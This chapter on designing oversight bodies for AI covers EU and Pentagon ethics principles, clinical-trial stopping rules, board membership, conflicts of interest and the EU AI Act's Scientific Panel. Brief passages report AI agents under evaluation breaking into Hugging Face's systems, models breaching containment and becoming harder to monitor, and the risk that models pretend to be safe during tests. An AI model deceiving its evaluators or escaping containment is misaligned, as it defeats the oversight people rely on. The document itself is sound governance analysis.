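Some drafters want to rule out certain uses of AI altogether. In 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members came from technology companies, charities and universities. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text in April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published*, from a Cambridge research centre whose co-founder Jaan Tallinn was in the group, lists the seven requirements:

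- People must be able to oversee AI systems and make their own choices.
- The systems must be safe and technically robust.
- They must respect privacy, and their operators must manage data properly.
- Their workings must be transparent.
- They must treat different groups of people fairly.
- They should be good for society and the environment.
- Someone must be accountable for them.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, including lethal autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens. The final guidelines had none, and AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, based on interviews with members, blames industry for this. Metzinger told AlgorithmWatch that the text was still the best in the world on its subject, but in a newspaper article he called the guidelines "deliberately vague", according to extracts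 in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. Haggstrom (2019), who had helped Metzinger with passages that the group did not use, shared his disappointment.

These accounts come from people who lost the argument. The final guidelines did contain warnings, and Biometric Update's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI published by European Commission* highlights "critical concerns" about biometric identification. But a red line bans anyone from building or using a technology, while officials who read about a critical concern still have to work out what to do.

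Metzinger thought only the next Commission could realistically write convincing red lines. That Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act that legislators adopted in 2024 bans social scoring and restricts police use of real-time facial recognition in public. The Act does not cover military AI, so it does not ban autonomous weapons. The seven requirements appear in an introductory passage as non-binding principles, but several also became legal duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, data governance and robustness. Environmental well-being, however, is mostly left to voluntary codes.

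The experts supplied many of the headings, but legislators had to add what the guidelines lacked, such as definitions of the banned uses, exceptions, responsible authorities and fines.

### The Pentagon's principles

The US Defense Department adopted its advisers' text almost in full. In 2018 it asked the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside technologists, to propose ethical principles for military AI. After 15 months of consultation, the 16-member board voted for five principles and 12 recommendations at a public meeting in October 2019, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles*. Under these principles, AI was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department could accept, change or reject the advice, according to CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*, and it announced on 24 February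 2020 that it had adopted the principles.

The Defense Department made small changes to the board's wording on equity. In ANSI's *Defense Innovation Board Report on AI Features Ethics Principles, Recommendations* (2019), the board asked for deliberate steps to "avoid unintended bias" that would inadvertently harm people. In the version reproduced in the U.S. Army's *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics*, the department promises deliberate steps to "minimize" unintended bias and no longer mentions harm. "Minimize" is weaker, but the change may not have mattered much, because both versions require only "deliberate steps" and neither includes a measure of bias, a responsible official or a deadline.

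On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026). He neither mentioned nor repealed the principles, but he redefined "Responsible AI" to include using models free of company policies that might limit lawful military uses. He also told the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy did not mention the ethical use of AI. Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) concluded that the Pentagon was "de-emphasizing, if not abandoning" it.

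Hegseth's memo is better drafted than the principles, whatever one thinks of its aims. He gave a named under secretary 180 days to put "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. Anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive non-statutory requirements, and this power appears to cover the principles, which the department had adopted as its own policy. Officials who want to rely on the principles have no comparable deadlines or powers.

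Later that month, Hegseth merged the Defense Innovation Board with another advisory body, according to the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). The old board had held public meetings. Its successor planned a closed three-day meeting for May 2026, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026).

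A former senior defence official told Washington Technology that such policies are "window dressing" as long as the standards for testing military software stay high. This is partly right, because a failed test can keep a system out of use, which a principle about bias usually can't do. But in May 2025 the Pentagon had also cut the office that oversees testing by about half.

### Stopping rules in clinical trials

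The most exact model for a mandate is the data and safety monitoring board, which many clinical trials use to review results while the trial is still running. The University of Washington lecture notes *Interim Monitoring* describe a typical board as three to nine outside experts, including doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist. They usually meet once or twice a year to check safety, data quality, and whether the treatment has already proved effective or has no realistic chance of doing so. The board only makes recommendations, but the trial's sponsor almost always accepts them.

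The board's charter sets in advance how strong the evidence must be before the board recommends stopping a trial. In a hypothetical trial of a heart drug, half of the 1,000 patients get the drug, and the board looks at the results after every 200 patients. At each look, statisticians calculate a z-score, the difference between the two groups divided by the typical size of a difference due to chance. If the drug does nothing, a single look will produce a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96 only 5 percent of the time.

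The board looks at the data five times. If it recommended stopping whenever the z-score passed 1.96, the chance of a false alarm for a useless drug would be 14.2 percent. That chance would rise to 19.3 percent with ten looks and 100 percent with unlimited looks.

In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a solution that is strict at first and relaxes later. At look number *i*, the z-score must reach *a*/√*i*, where statisticians choose *a* so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial is 5 percent. For five equally spaced looks, *a* is 4.562. The p-value in the table is the probability that a useless drug would produce a z-score at least that extreme, in either direction, at that look.

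| Look | Patients so far | z-score needed to stop | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4.562 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 400 | 3.226 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 600 | 2.634 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 800 | 2.281 | 0.0226 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.040 | 0.0414 |

A z-score of 2.5 after 400 patients would not be enough to stop the trial, but the same score after 800 would be.

The rule requires the same total lead each time the board looks at the results. If about half the patients recover, the drug group needs roughly 33 more recoveries than the other group. After 1,000 patients that could be 267 recoveries against 234, a modest difference. After 200 patients it could be about 67 against 34, so the drug would have to look five times as effective per patient. The stricter early test makes sense because early results come from few people, so a short run of luck can make a useless drug look good. Staff may also still be making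 mistakes with the trial's procedures.

This caution raises the z-score required at the final look only from 1.96 to 2.040, and the trial needs under 3 percent more patients than one without early looks, according to a worked example from the University of Athens. Stuart Pocock's method instead sets the same boundary of 2.413 at all five looks. That makes it easier to stop early but harder to show at the end that the drug works, and Pocock himself recommends against it. By choosing a boundary, whoever writes the charter also chooses how readily the board should stop early. Wittes (2022), in *Interim Boundaries or Guidelines*, sums up the message to the board as "please stop early" for Pocock's boundary and "don't stop early!" for O'Brien and Fleming's.

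A later method, by Gordon Lan and David DeMets, fixes how much of the 5 percent the board may have used by each stage of the trial. The board can then look when it needs to, provided that it does not time its looks according to the results. This would suit AI better than a fixed calendar, since companies release models at irregular intervals.

An oversight body can copy clinical trials by writing down, before anyone sees a result, how many times it will look at the data, what threshold will trigger action and what that action will be. The statistics are harder to copy because a trial usually has one main outcome, such as survival, whereas an oversight body may test a model for help with hacking, help with biological weapons, bias and much else. If it runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a harmless model has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one. It could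 make every test stricter, but it would then miss more real dangers. To combine the results into one score, somebody would have to decide how to weigh different harms, such as bias and an attack on a hospital.

The heart drug also stays the same from the first look to the fifth, whereas a company may have altered its model several times between tests, so the institute cannot simply add the results together. Unlike drugs, AI systems might also become capable of deceiving their operators and only pretending to be safe during a test, as Schuett and colleagues warn.

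Copying O'Brien and Fleming's strict early boundary creates another problem. The boundary protects patients and doctors from believing too soon that a drug works. The corresponding mistake in AI is believing too soon that a model is safe, so a strict early boundary makes sense for permission to release a model. It makes much less sense for a ten-day delay, which costs the company some money if the alarm is false and may prevent an irreversible mistake if the alarm is true. Trials can likewise use one boundary for benefit and another for harm.

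### Drafting errors and how they show

When nobody can measure an aim, staff often fill their reports with counts of meetings, training sessions or arrests. Another sign of an unclear aim is that both sides of a dispute claim the mandate supports them, as happened in London over bias. Drafters can catch the problem early by asking two people to judge the same invented case separately. If one finds a breach and the other doesn't, the aim needs a definition or a number.

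If a mandate includes an action that nobody has the authority to take, the problem may go unnoticed until the first emergency. Typical signs are sentences with "the institute" or "the department" as the subject, and powers that no law or contract provides. The drafters can usually expose the gap with a rehearsal, in which they give staff an invented test result on a Monday, with six successes out of 50, and ask who will do what by Wednesday. If the head of testing and the director each expect the other to sign the order, the drafters have found the error before an emergency.

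A sponsor's power to change the scope alone is easy to overlook while the sponsor and the board agree. It becomes clear when new aims appear in a press release or memo before the board has given an opinion, or when old aims stop appearing. Kyle's change of focus at the British institute and Hegseth's strategy both came from the top in this way. In Western Australia, the board can only request changes to its own terms. Elected ministers need to be able to change priorities, so fixing the scope permanently would be a mistake. With a 30-day wait and a published opinion, the minister could still drop hospitals from the invented mandate, but hospital managers would find out beforehand.

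## Choosing members and giving them information, money and time

Board members could make good use of their 30 days to comment on a change to the invented mandate if they understood the hospital test and had seen its results, but probably not if they owed their seats to the minister and met twice a year. Whoever sets up the board largely determines whether members can use that period well, by choosing the first members and deciding what information, money and time to give them.

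### Who appoints the first members and their successors

A company's directors can appoint the first members themselves, as Axon's did. This is quick, and the members start with the directors' trust, which matters if they can only advise. But it also means the directors choose their own critics. Meta instead used a formation committee to find the first members. Schuett and colleagues think such a committee will often be advisable, because choosing well takes time and expertise, and a bad first choice can make the board fail. The company still has some influence, since someone has to appoint the committee.

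An open call finds people the organisers don't know. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that more than 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats on the UN's scientific panel on AI. At 15 minutes per application, one person would need 16 weeks of full-time work to read them all, so a small institute may prefer to ask a few outside organisations to suggest candidates.

Boards usually choose their own new members. Anyone, including the company's directors and the public, can suggest candidates for Meta's Oversight Board, and a special committee reviews their qualifications and runs a background check. If the company chooses new members instead, it can change the board's direction without dismissing anyone. For example, if nine members serve three-year terms and three terms end each year, the company will have picked six of the nine after two years.

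A board that fills its own seats is safe from that, but its members may choose people who think as they do, and no outsider can then correct a poor first selection. This method is also harder to justify in government than in a company. One compromise is to let outside groups, such as a hospital association and a scientific academy, each nominate candidates for particular seats, and let the minister or the board choose among them.

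### Google's eight advisers

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019, to complement its internal procedures for applying its AI principles. Google (2019) wanted the council to "provide a diverse set of perspectives". ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI* names the eight members:

- Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioural economist who studies privacy
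- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician
- Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist
- William Joseph Burns, a former American diplomat
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher
- Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company
- Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank
- De Kai, a computer scientist

Some of the plan was sensible. The council was to meet four times that year, starting in April, and Google would publish a report on its discussions. Kent Walker, the executive in charge, wanted to ask the members what agenda they would set.

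Employees objected to James. Business Insider reported that she had called transgender women "biological males". In an open letter, the group Googlers Against Transphobia and Hate argued that by appointing her, Google was endorsing her views as "worthy of inclusion in its decision making". Almost a thousand people, including academics and other outsiders, had signed by 1 April, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). A copy in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) attributes the letter to 2,476 Google employees.

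Acquisti resigned, saying that the council was not "the right forum" for him to do this work. According to the letter, which Boing Boing (2019) reprinted in part, the person who took credit for appointing James defended the choice as ensuring "diversity of thought". On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google added a note to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). Google wrote that the council could not function as the company wanted "in the current environment" and that the company was ending it.

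The signatories objected to what James had said about trans people and immigrants. The defence of her had some merit, because Google's products affect conservatives as much as anyone and a council without any would have been less representative. But it only explained why Google wanted a conservative and didn't address her remarks. If Google had published its criteria and had to show how each candidate met them, somebody would probably have raised those remarks before the announcement.

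Once the names were public, Google had no good options. Keeping James might have led to more resignations. Removing her would have shown that enough signatures could unseat a member for her opinions, which a careful charter forbids. The better a charter protects sitting members, the more carefully the organisation has to check them before they join. It should also tell every candidate who else is likely to serve, so that nobody learns it from the press and resigns.

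Google also had reason to expect protests from its staff. It had written its AI principles in 2018 after thousands of employees signed a petition against its work for the Pentagon. Asking some of those employees about a shortlist of candidates would have risked a leak, but a leak about one candidate would have done less damage than closing the whole council.

### Size and expertise

Schuett and colleagues found that most ethics boards had between 10 and 20 members, and they suggest adding members as the number of cases grows. A larger board can cover more fields and go into more detail, and one member with a conflict of interest has a smaller share of the vote. Members of a smaller board find it easier to talk and agree.

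They expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise. CMS would add someone who can explain the board's work to the public and someone who knows how medical research boards handle ethical questions. A board that reviews the hospital test would need a statistician, someone who has run a hospital during a computer failure, and at least two people who can read a hacking evaluation. If only one member can read it and she is ill or has a conflict of interest, the others have to accept whatever the company's evaluators tell them.

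Senior people can usually get information and influence managers more easily, which matters most on a board that can only advise. They also tend to have less time, and junior people often do the work. A famous member may bring the company good publicity but contribute little to the board. Members from groups that an AI system is likely to harm may need help with technical papers, so the board should budget for that help.

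### Terms and removal

Members of Meta's board serve three-year terms and can renew them twice, so a member can stay for nine years. Renewable terms let a board keep good members and drop absent ones, but a member who wants another term has a reason not to annoy whoever grants it. On Meta's board, a committee of members recommends renewals, which gives the company less influence over them. A single term of five or six years would remove the problem, but a technical expert's knowledge of AI can go out of date much sooner. Shorter terms, renewable by the other members, are probably better for the technical seats.

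Listing the grounds for removing a member early, in the charter, makes it harder to invent one during a dispute. Reasonable grounds include hiding a conflict of interest, leaking confidential information and missing several meetings in a row. "Bringing the company into disrepute" is a poor ground because almost any public criticism would qualify. The other members should vote on the removal. On a board of nine, a two-thirds majority of the other eight would be six votes.

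### Pay and hours

Axon paid its advisers $5,000 a year, another $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and travel costs. The board had two official meetings a year, so a member who attended both earned $15,000, two thirds of it from meetings. Attendance fees encourage members to turn up, but if the company decides how often the board meets, it also controls part of their pay. A flat annual fee therefore protects their independence better.

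Members of Meta's board work part-time for a reported six-figure salary. This pay lets people give up other work, but someone who depends on it has more to lose if the company closes the board. Unpaid members have no salary to lose, but they usually need private wealth or another employer, which may take money from AI companies. Schuett and colleagues think it is reasonable to leave members unpaid only if the work is part-time or light.

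They know of no external board that requires full-time work. In the invented case, with 14 days until release, a member who works one or two hours a week has two to four hours to read the results, question the evaluators and vote. A member who works 15 to 20 hours a week has 30 to 40. Full-time members would understand the company even better, but few qualified people are free to take such a job. A board could instead have a part-time chair and two part-time technical members, who prepare each case for six colleagues with lighter duties. Those six would then depend on the other three for most of what they know.

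### How few votes can decide

Suppose a nine-member board has a quorum of five and decides by a majority of those present. If only five members attend, three votes decide, so a third of the members can commit the whole board. A quorum of seven would require at least four votes. But if each member independently attends four meetings out of five, the board would miss a quorum of seven 26 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a quorum of five.

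Recusals make this harder. If recused members do not count towards the quorum, each recusal makes it more likely that the meeting cannot decide anything. If they do count, very few people might vote. The table shows both problems for a quorum of five, again assuming each member attends four meetings out of five. The last column assumes that recused members attend and that a majority of those voting is enough.

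| Members recused | Members who may vote | Chance of a quorum if recused members don't count | Fewest votes that can decide if they do count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 98% | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 94% | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 85% | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 66% | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 33% | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0% | 1 |

Four recusals are quite possible on a board that draws its technical members from AI research. All five remaining members must then attend to make a quorum. A charter can name substitutes in advance. Two substitutes would bring the number of voters back up to seven and raise the chance of a quorum to 85 percent. The charter can also require at least four votes in favour of any decision, however many members attend.

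Under a rule that requires a majority of those present, abstaining has the same effect as voting against. If only votes cast count and two of the five members present abstain, two members can outvote the third. Meta's board does not let members abstain when they deliberate on a case, and it does not allow proxy votes. Proxies make a quorum easier to reach, but the absent member votes without hearing the discussion.

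The notice period for meetings can matter as much as the quorum. Meta's board gives at least eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting, so it could not call one in time to discuss a release due in 14 days. It normally gives at least two days' notice of a remote meeting.

### The UN panel and its donors

On 21 September 2026 the UN's panel, which assesses AI for the member states, published a brief on an incident at OpenAI in which AI agents under evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN, 2026) described the panel's members as 40 independent experts. Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI companies it assessed.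 According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The UN's selection procedure allowed for members with conflicts, so that acknowledgement is not an admission of bias. According to Kahl, the UN assessed candidates' declarations of interests before nominating them and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. But outsiders had no way to judge how well this worked. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) had pointed out in July that the panel published no declarations by individual members and named its funders without giving amounts or conditions. The funders were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry.

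In its brief, the panel criticised OpenAI, saying the immediate lesson from the incident was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" and warning that stopping these agents was no assurance of controlling more capable ones. This is evidence against the suspicion that donors bought the company a favourable verdict. Influence over the choice of subjects is harder to rule out. Tucker and colleagues noted that the panel's first report concentrated on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which matched the research interests of some of its most prominent members, and gave much less space to harms from existing systems. They did not doubt those members' integrity, but they wanted the panel to explain how it ranked its topics. Recusal from votes on OpenAI would not address this, because members choose topics before any vote on a particular company.

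One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, had received money from the Omidyar Network. The article disclosed both ties, so its readers could take them into account, but readers of the panel's reports could not do this for the panel members' ties.

### The adviser whose organisation won a grant

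The British dispute is about the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute's fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. In July 2025 the UK government named an expert advisory board for the fund. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists and now a co-chair of the UN panel. By February 2026 the fund had chosen 60 projects, including one that Bengio leads at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded.

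In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what part the advisory board played in funding decisions, what interests its members had declared, what recusal arrangements applied and how much LawZero had received. According to Kahl, the government replied that LawZero had been awarded up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff costs and overheads, and that the advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". The money goes to LawZero as an organisation. The reply did not address declarations or recusals.

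The AI Security Institute's description of the competition is consistent with what the government said about grant selection. More than 800 applications arrived from 42 countries. The institute says it shortlisted 101 of them, and that expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. LawZero therefore won its grant through this competition, and its project did not need the advisory board's vote.

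But an adviser can also affect a competition before anyone applies. If a board persuades a fund to favour one approach to AI safety, it helps every applicant who uses that approach, possibly including its own members. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, the fund launched and opened for applications on 30 July 2025. The government announced the advisers the same day, so they could have influenced the first call only if officials had consulted them beforehand. Kahl found no public answer on whether officials had done so. He presents this as a question for the institute and makes no allegation against Bengio.

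Kahl focuses more on how the roles combine. In April 2025 the government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, a research institute that Bengio had also founded. Mila was to employ researchers and writers for the International AI Safety Report, which he chaired, so the choice had a practical reason. Officials did assess conflicts of interest, but when a member of the Lords asked them to publish the assessment, a minister answered that the law required only confirmation that it existed. Each decision may have been sound on its own, but Kahl complains that nobody has shown that officials considered them together.

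Like Bengio, another adviser had other ties. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, was on the same advisory board. The UK AI Security Institute says OpenAI and Anthropic are among the fund's backers.

### When recusal is not enough

Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, when he decided to take a job at Anthropic. He was a chair rather than an outside adviser, but the case shows that recusal may not be enough to keep someone in post. Officials learned of his plan on 31 July 2026, and in August they agreed that he could stay if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit the company. The job became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee,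 told the government that the two roles created "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford resigned on 6 September, saying he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work.

Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. McDonald (2026), the minister responsible, set out stricter terms for those two months. Clifford had to withdraw from decisions about the wider AI sector that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic, even indirectly. Because of its chair's next job, ARIA, a public research agency, could not agree to any partnership with Anthropic during that time, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the rules. Recusal causes little disruption when a conflict affects one decision in 20, but for the chair of an agency that funds a lot of AI research, a conflict like this could affect a large part of the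 job.

Disclosure is a less demanding way to handle conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN's AI panel to publish itemised declarations and, since disclosure does not remove a conflict, to have a standing committee with recusal rules. They also propose pooled funding, so that no single donor pays for a given report. Some candidates will refuse to publish their finances, but a board can reduce that problem by publishing the source of each interest and only a broad range for its value.

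Banning members with ties to AI companies is the clearest remedy for conflicts of interest, but it also excludes the most candidates. Suppose 60 people in the world could properly judge the hospital test, and 40 of them have worked for an AI company, taken its money for research or owned its shares in the past three years. Banning all those ties leaves 20 candidates. If one in five accepts, the board gets four technical members, and a second board with the same rule will struggle to find any. The ban may also exclude the people who know best how a company could make a dangerous model look safe.

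A board can limit the ban to ties that give a member a direct stake in the company's success, mainly current pay and shares. Members with past jobs or research grants could recuse themselves for a fixed period, and members would disclose any other ties. If the board advises on funding, members should also disclose whether they expect to apply for it, and those who do should stay out of discussions about which research the fund will support. These funding rules would have answered most of the House of Lords question in advance.

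### What members can see, spend and publish

Even a board with no conflicts of interest can do little if the company decides what the board reads. DeepMind Health, the part of the London AI company DeepMind that worked with hospitals, had a public panel of outside reviewers. According to CMS, the panel first met in June 2016 and planned to meet four times a year and publish its findings annually. DeepMind also had an internal ethics board for its AI research, but would not name its members. CMS argues that the health reviewers were arguably accountable to the public because anyone could read their reports.

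A panel that meets four times a year may take three months to discuss a fault that appears just after a meeting, and its annual report may not mention the fault until much later. More frequent reports would help patients and hospitals, but CMS warns that publication can reveal confidential information, create security risks and help competitors. DeepMind's panel ended after the company announced in November 2018 that its health team would join Google. Reviewers who belong to one division can lose their place when the company reorganises, however good their work is, so their terms should cover what happens to them and to their unpublished findings.

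Money limits what a board can check for itself. A board for the invented company might have these yearly costs:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Members' fees | 9 members × 24 days × $800 | $172,800 |
| Staff | 2 people × $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Outside tests of models | 2 tests × $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Legal advice and travel | Fixed allowance | $50,000 |
| **Total** | | **$622,800** |

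Without the staff and the outside tests, the board would cost about a third as much, but it would have to rely on the company for nearly all its information. The company should not be able to withhold the money after an unwelcome report. Meta pays for its board through a trust, and a smaller company could pay a year in advance into an account the board controls.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that, to learn what never reaches a formal report, some board members attend research teams' meetings and the board invite engineers to help it interpret test results. But members who spend time with a team may come to like it and find it harder to criticise. The board could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. An engineer who has found a severe flaw may trust outsiders more than her manager, but only if she knows that the board will protect her and that at least one member has experience with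 such cases.

A contract can turn most of this into obligations. For the invented company, it might read:

> The company will send the board its evaluators' results on the day management receives them. Board members may speak to any evaluator without a manager present, and the company may not punish an employee for answering the board's questions. Each January the company will pay the board's budget for the year into an account that the board controls. The board may publish any report after giving the company five working days to request cuts, which the company may request only to protect trade secrets or personal data, or to withhold anything that would help an attacker. If the company and the board disagree about a cut, an independent lawyer will decide within two working days. If the company closes the board or the division it reviews, the board will keep its access and budget for six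 months and may publish a final report.

If a release is 14 days away, the five days for cuts would use up much of the remaining time. The board could still publish a one-sentence objection immediately, without any test results, and publish the full report once the two sides have settled the cuts.

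## Advisory boards to government AI oversight bodies

Governments seldom sign contracts with their advisers, so a board's access to information, freedom to publish and power to make demands depend on the document that created it. That document may be anything from an act of parliament to a minister's press release. The EU has the most developed design. Articles 67 and 68 of its AI Act require the European Commission to have two boards: an Advisory Forum of companies, charities and academics, and a smaller Scientific Panel of experts. The Commission appointed both on 1 June 2026.

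### The Scientific Panel

The panel mainly helps the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, members help develop methods for evaluating models, advise on which models carry systemic risk and alert the AI Office to dangerous ones. They can also support national authorities that ask for help. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's working rules.

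The regulation caps the panel at 60 members. Each EU country, along with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, gets one to three seats if it has qualified applicants. At least four fifths of the members must come from these countries, so a full panel can have at most 12 from elsewhere. The European Commission's list has 11, including two Americans, two Britons and two Canadians, one of whom is Yoshua Bengio. A drawback of the quota is that the Commission could take at most three experts each from France and Germany, however many good ones applied. But every member state has at least one national on the panel, which makes it harder for any government to dismiss the members as other countries' experts.

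The EU's earlier High-Level Expert Group included people from technology companies. Members of the panel, however, may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Past jobs don't disqualify anyone, and two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Members declare their interests and those of close relatives, and the Commission has to publish the declarations. The UN had not published declarations for its own panel by July 2026. The Commission can dismiss a member who loses this independence or leaks confidential information, but the regulation does not make unwelcome advice a ground for dismissal.

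The panel still depends on the AI Office in several ways. The AI Office and the Commission's research service jointly run the secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and, after consulting the chair, chooses which members work on each task. It pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members may also prepare alerts on their own initiative, which is the work that most needs independence, but they are apparently not paid for it.

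Access to companies' documents is also narrow. Even when a third of the panel backs a request for documents, the rapporteur (the member in charge of the task) must show that the task is impossible without them and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide and must give reasons for a refusal. If the documents arrive, only the rapporteur and two contributors may read them. An alert that relied on the documents would need 31 votes, including at least 28 from members who knew only what their colleagues had told them about the contents.

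### How a qualified alert works

Suppose a company sells a model in the EU, and three members of the panel suspect that it helps untrained people break into hospital networks. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, they need "reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, which is much less than proof. Results from a hospital test like the one in the invented mandate would probably be enough, but a general worry that models are getting better at hacking probably wouldn't, because it isn't about a particular risk from this model. The three must give the facts and their reasons and name a contact at the company, and they can add evidence they gathered themselves.

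An alert then needs a simple majority of all the panel's members, so 31 of the 60 have to vote for it however many take part. If only 40 vote, that is more than three quarters of the votes. The regulation lets the panel provide for a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. If the panel's rules allowed this for alerts, absent members would help an alert pass instead of blocking it.

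The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, say on 1 March. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, so its deadline is 15 March. That alone would use up all 14 days the hypothetical company had left before its release. But the two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides. If it asks on 12 March and the panel answers on 22 March, the new deadline is 5 April. The regulation does not limit how often the AI Office may ask.

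If the AI Office takes up the alert, it can go as far as asking the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before it acts, it must inform the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative, and the secretariat must name three panel members to advise on the measures. The AI Office can also close the alert without acting. It must give the panel reasons for refusing a request for documents, but the regulation does not require reasons for closing an alert. The regulation's list of what the secretariat must publish does not mention alerts, though it includes the panel's "opinions or recommendations", which might cover them. The AI Office's only firm duty is therefore to reach a decision on time, and the public may never learn that the panel issued an alert.

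### What the panel has done so far

By late November 2026 the panel did not appear to have issued an alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions none, although the Commission might not have announced one.

Companies' duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission gained its full powers of investigation. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that officials planned to use the panel's alerts to monitor models during that year. But the Commission took more than eight months after applications closed to choose the panel's members, so the panel had no one to issue alerts for ten of the twelve months.

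The panel existed by the time OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and the incident became a political issue. It held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, whether people can still monitor the newest models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, state whether the EU was affected and explain what they had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Monitoring had been on the panel's agenda on 9 October, which suggests that the experts influenced the questions, though the AI Office could easily have thought of this one itself.

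None of this required an alert, because the Commission has been able to question companies on its own initiative since August 2026. An alert would matter more if the AI Office were reluctant to act, for example because of a trade dispute with the United States. But the AI Office could then also close the alert without explanation. The panel's main hope would be to embarrass the Commission, which it can't do in private. The power would be much more useful if the AI Office had to publish each alert within 30 days, with trade secrets removed, along with its reasons for closing it.

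The AI Office might struggle to act even if it is willing. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office may also lack legal power in some cases. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Office can act against a model that a company is still testing, even if the model has already got into real computer systems. The Commission maintains that companies' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. If he is right, the Office might be unable to act on an alert about an unreleased model, however strong the evidence.

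The panel may have more influence on the AI Office's aims through its ordinary work. In November members started to plan projects on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, and the AI Office invited them to suggest further topics. A good test for manipulation would give the AI Office something to enforce, whereas a risk that nobody can measure tends to stop being a priority. The AI Office still decides which suggestions to take up.

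### The Advisory Forum

The Advisory Forum represents interests as well as expertise. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains that the AI Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial members, and between small and large companies. Five organisations have permanent seats: the EU's fundamental rights agency, its cybersecurity agency and three standards bodies. The other members serve two-year terms, renewable once.

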